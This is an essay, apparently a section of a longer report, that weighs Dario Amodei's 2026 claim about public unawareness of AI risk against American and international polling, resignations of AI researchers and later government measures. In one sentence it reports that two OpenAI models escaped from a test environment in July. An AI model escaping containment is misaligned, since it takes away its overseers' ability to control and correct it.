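Researchers could also ask the public how they picture AI. *From tools to thieves* (2025) describes a study that collected ordinary people's metaphors for AI and grouped them under headings such as "genie", "library" and "lifeform". One participant used a water image, comparing AI to a winding river. Running such a survey before and after a widely reported interview would show whether more people had started to think of AI as a wave, but not whether they got the idea from Amodei or Musk.

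The phrase "trick of the light" would be easier to trace than the tsunami image, because none of the earlier speakers used it. If somebody else used both in a speech about AI, Amodei would be the likely source. The misquotation about standing on the shore could similarly be traced to the Indian press, since anybody who repeats it as Amodei's has relied on the news coverage.

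## Was the public as unaware as Amodei said?

Most Americans were already worried about AI before Kamath released the interview, and most wanted the government to do more about it, so Amodei was largely wrong about their awareness of the risks. He may have been right that few people expected human-level AI soon, but no early-2026 poll was found that measured this directly. His complaint about governments was exaggerated but not baseless.

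The tsunami passage makes three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- **People did not see how close human-level AI was.** A pollster would have to define human-level AI and ask when, if ever, people expect it.
- **People had not grasped the risks.** Questions about worry help, and so do questions about how AI ranks against other problems, since a person can call something dangerous and then forget about it.
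- **Governments had not acted.** Only laws, orders and enforcement count here.

Polls of the general public test only part of what Amodei meant. He made much the same complaint on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he called the "lack of public recognition" the most surprising thing of the past three years. He included people "within the bubble", so his complaint also covered some who follow AI closely.

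### American polls around the time of the interview

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, finishing the day before the episode came out (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Of those surveyed, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% weren't sure. Asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, 40% expected it to be negative and 16% positive.

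In a January Fox News poll, six in ten registered voters thought the *use* of AI in the United States was moving too quickly. About 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, a share that had hardly changed since 2023.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) covers a shorter period, the next ten years. 42% of respondents expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, and 17% expected it to be positive. The center surveyed 1,330 US citizens between 17 February and 20 March, so some of them answered after the interview.

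Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March. Of these, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it, up from 69% in April 2025.

People were worried about work too. Gambino, reporting on the Stanford event, cited a 2025 Pew survey in which 64% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years.

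These answers undermine Amodei's claim on People by WTF (2026) that governments hadn't acted because the public was unaware of the risks. About seven in ten Americans already wanted more regulation ten months before the interview, so much of the inaction, at least in Washington, must have another cause.

One possible explanation is that people worried about AI without caring much about it as a political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI.

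That is the best evidence for Amodei's claim that people hadn't properly grasped the risks. Still, these voters agreed that the danger was real, even as they went on worrying about other things. Some may have answered "likely" without much thought, and others may believe in the danger but see nothing a politician could do about it. Voters could also list only two issues, which left little room for AI if they had more urgent problems, such as overdue rent.

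### Worry without human-level AI

A person can fear AI and still think human-level systems are decades away, or impossible. Pew found that 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, which today's software could already do. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use.

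Some people may even want AI to slow down because they think it works poorly. Quinnipiac found that 76% trusted AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. Someone who finds chatbots unreliable, and keeps encountering them at work and on customer service lines, could easily say that AI is advancing too quickly.

The long horizons in these questions also make the answers hard to interpret. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 could predict fewer jobs within 20 years, but so could someone who expects only better office software.

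The closest repeated question comes from the polling firm YouGov, which, according to Our World in Data (2026), asks Americans twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The answers don't help test Amodei's claim, because a yes counts the same whether the person is thinking of 2028 or 2090.

Some indirect evidence supports him. In March, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would probably reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Both views could be right if the losses are small or fall mainly on people looking for a first job. But if most workers had expected AI to match them at nearly every mental task within a few years, far more than 30% should have been worried about their own jobs, which suggests that most didn't expect this.

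Other answers suggest more awareness. When asked about the pace of AI development, 51% said it was faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. The people who said faster had noticed the speed and were not explaining it away, although the question doesn't show what they had expected.

People who said they knew more about AI were also more worried about it. Of those who said they knew a great deal, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. That fits Amodei's view that awareness brings concern. But people who are already worried may read more about AI, and the figures rely on people's own estimates of what they know.

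### India, Europe and elsewhere

Amodei was speaking in Bengaluru, and he complained about "society", not about Americans specifically. No survey of Indian opinion from around the time of the interview was found, so his claim remains untested in India.

International surveys from later in the year suggest that Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In its 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that 35% of Americans called AI's current impact on society negative, 10% called it positive, and a majority thought it was mixed.

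Gallup found a similar divide across 37 countries. Diego-Rosell (2026) reported in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighed concern overall but that worry was high in Western countries. Chalfant (2026) noted in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* that people with positive feelings outnumbered those with negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries.

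Excitement about AI is no better a measure of awareness than fear of it. For example, a student in Bengaluru could expect human-level AI by the end of her degree and look forward to it. Amodei would have no reason to call her unaware, though he might think she underestimated the danger.

### How American opinion moved

Pollsters word their questions so differently that only repeats of the same question give a reliable trend. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. The gap depended partly on whether respondents could choose a middle answer, which 37% did when Pew offered one in June.

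The table shows questions that the same pollster asked more than once. The figures for the Bentley-Gallup survey, which Gallup runs with Bentley University, come from Semafor.

| Answer | Before 2026 | February to May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March) | 53% |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March) | – |
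| AI does more harm than good (Bentley-Gallup) | 31% (2025) | nearly 40% (May) | – |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI (Pew) | 62% (2024) | 67% (February) | – |

Opinion clearly soured between 2025 and the spring of 2026, but Quinnipiac's comparison covers eleven months, and the interview could have affected only the last one. On the only question in the table that runs from spring to autumn, the result dropped two points, which is less than the March poll's margin of error.

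In October the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published another poll on the pace of AI. Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% of adults said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". Pew's figure for "too fast" in February was similar, at 63%, but this doesn't establish that opinion was unchanged, because Pew recorded 16% as not sure, and those people might have split in any direction if pressed. YouGov (2026) found 71% saying "too fast" in a poll of 9–11 May. Together the polls suggest that roughly two-thirds of Americans held this view all year, but they can't show much more.

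In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In total, 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This result can't be compared with Quinnipiac's 80% from March to show a change, because the March question was about AI in general.

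People can be concerned about a small chance of something terrible, as they are about house fires, so the 73% figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of Americans expect a catastrophe. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, while only 27% of Jain's voters had called extinction likely a few months earlier.

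The longest trend on this subject compares liberals with conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. More than four in ten people in both groups were therefore aware of the most extreme risk nearly three years before Amodei complained that nobody was.

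Even Frank Landymore, who had mocked the tsunami warning in February, covered a Politico poll on AI in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Most respondents accepted that AI could destroy humanity.

### Why Jacob Coxon's warning spread

Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

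Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, an article for Fortune, that the post drew more than 100 million views within days. Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Views of a short post aren't comparable to plays of a 68-minute podcast, but the Kamath interview drew no similar political response.

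A fairer comparison is with Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February, the month of the interview, warning that "the world is in peril". His post drew about a million views in 48 hours. Sharma had given up his job to say this, and he still reached about a hundredth of Coxon's audience. Amodei's mild wording and the choice of an Indian podcast may have limited his reach, but such warnings generally seem to have drawn little attention in February.

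One of Lichtenberg's two explanations was that the backlash against data centres had primed people to distrust the industry. Several organisations that track opinion found that opposition became a majority in February and March 2026. By September, Gallup and YouGov each found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre near them.

This explanation fits poorly with Lichtenberg's own figures. Jan Leike's post about resigning from OpenAI drew 6.1 million views in May 2024, when hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres. Sharma's drew about a sixth as many, just as the opposition was becoming a majority. If the backlash were the main cause, Sharma's post should have drawn more views than Leike's. The comparison isn't decisive, because Leike was better known and Sharma's count covers only two days. But Quinnipiac had also measured opposition at 65% by March, and a few more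 points by September can hardly account for a hundredfold difference in views, especially when most opponents were thinking about electricity bills.

Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others then hear it more often. A small accident at the start, such as which accounts share a post first, can decide whether it spreads widely. This would explain how nearly identical warnings reached such different audiences, but it could also explain any popular post after the fact. Testing it would require tracing who shared Coxon's post in its first hours and comparing that with Sharma's. Lichtenberg added that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

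He also mentioned, but gave less weight to, events since February. In July two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for government help with "deliberately pacing" AI. Then Coxon's senior colleagues publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

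This looks like a better explanation than data centres. By September people could cite an incident, several insiders were giving the same account, and Coxon had named both a harm and a date, which Amodei had not done in February. But these changes all happened at once, and a handful of resignations is too few to separate their effects.

### Amodei in September

Coxon also wrote that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". That fairly describes Amodei, who warned of a coming tsunami but said he was only "a bit disappointed". Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?* (2026).

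Amodei went further that weekend. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), published on 13 September, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, and "We need to slow down." Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him on the "need to pace the frontier".

This was a change of emphasis. In his January essay Amodei had called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and he told Kamath that he wanted regulation that "doesn't-slow-down-the-technology". His position had partly changed by June, when he wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios expected the June essay to revive the charge that his warnings serve his company.

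In the week before Kamath released the interview, 63% of Americans had already told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, 47% told Quinnipiac that AI companies should slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated.

His remark about lying also shifts some of the blame from the public to the industry. If the industry had been lying about the risks, some of the people who called the wave a trick of the light were repeating what the experts had told them. Amodei did not foresee everything either. He had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the technology was advancing roughly as he expected, but in September CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning* (2026), ran a video titled with his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress. In March, half of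 Americans had told Quinnipiac much the same about themselves.

### What governments did after February

Governments have done more since the interview, though many of the measures are voluntary. In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Amodei wanted the order to go further and require testing. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to the legal site Lawfare. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Congress has still not passed a law on frontier AI (the most capable models), although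 the newsletter Transformer counted three major proposals in early December. In Europe, the European Commission gained firmer powers on 2 August to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

None of this shows that the interview changed public opinion or policy. The Commission's new powers come from a law the EU adopted in 2024, and American opinion had turned against AI before most Americans could have heard of the podcast. No official is known to have cited the tsunami passage as a reason for any action.
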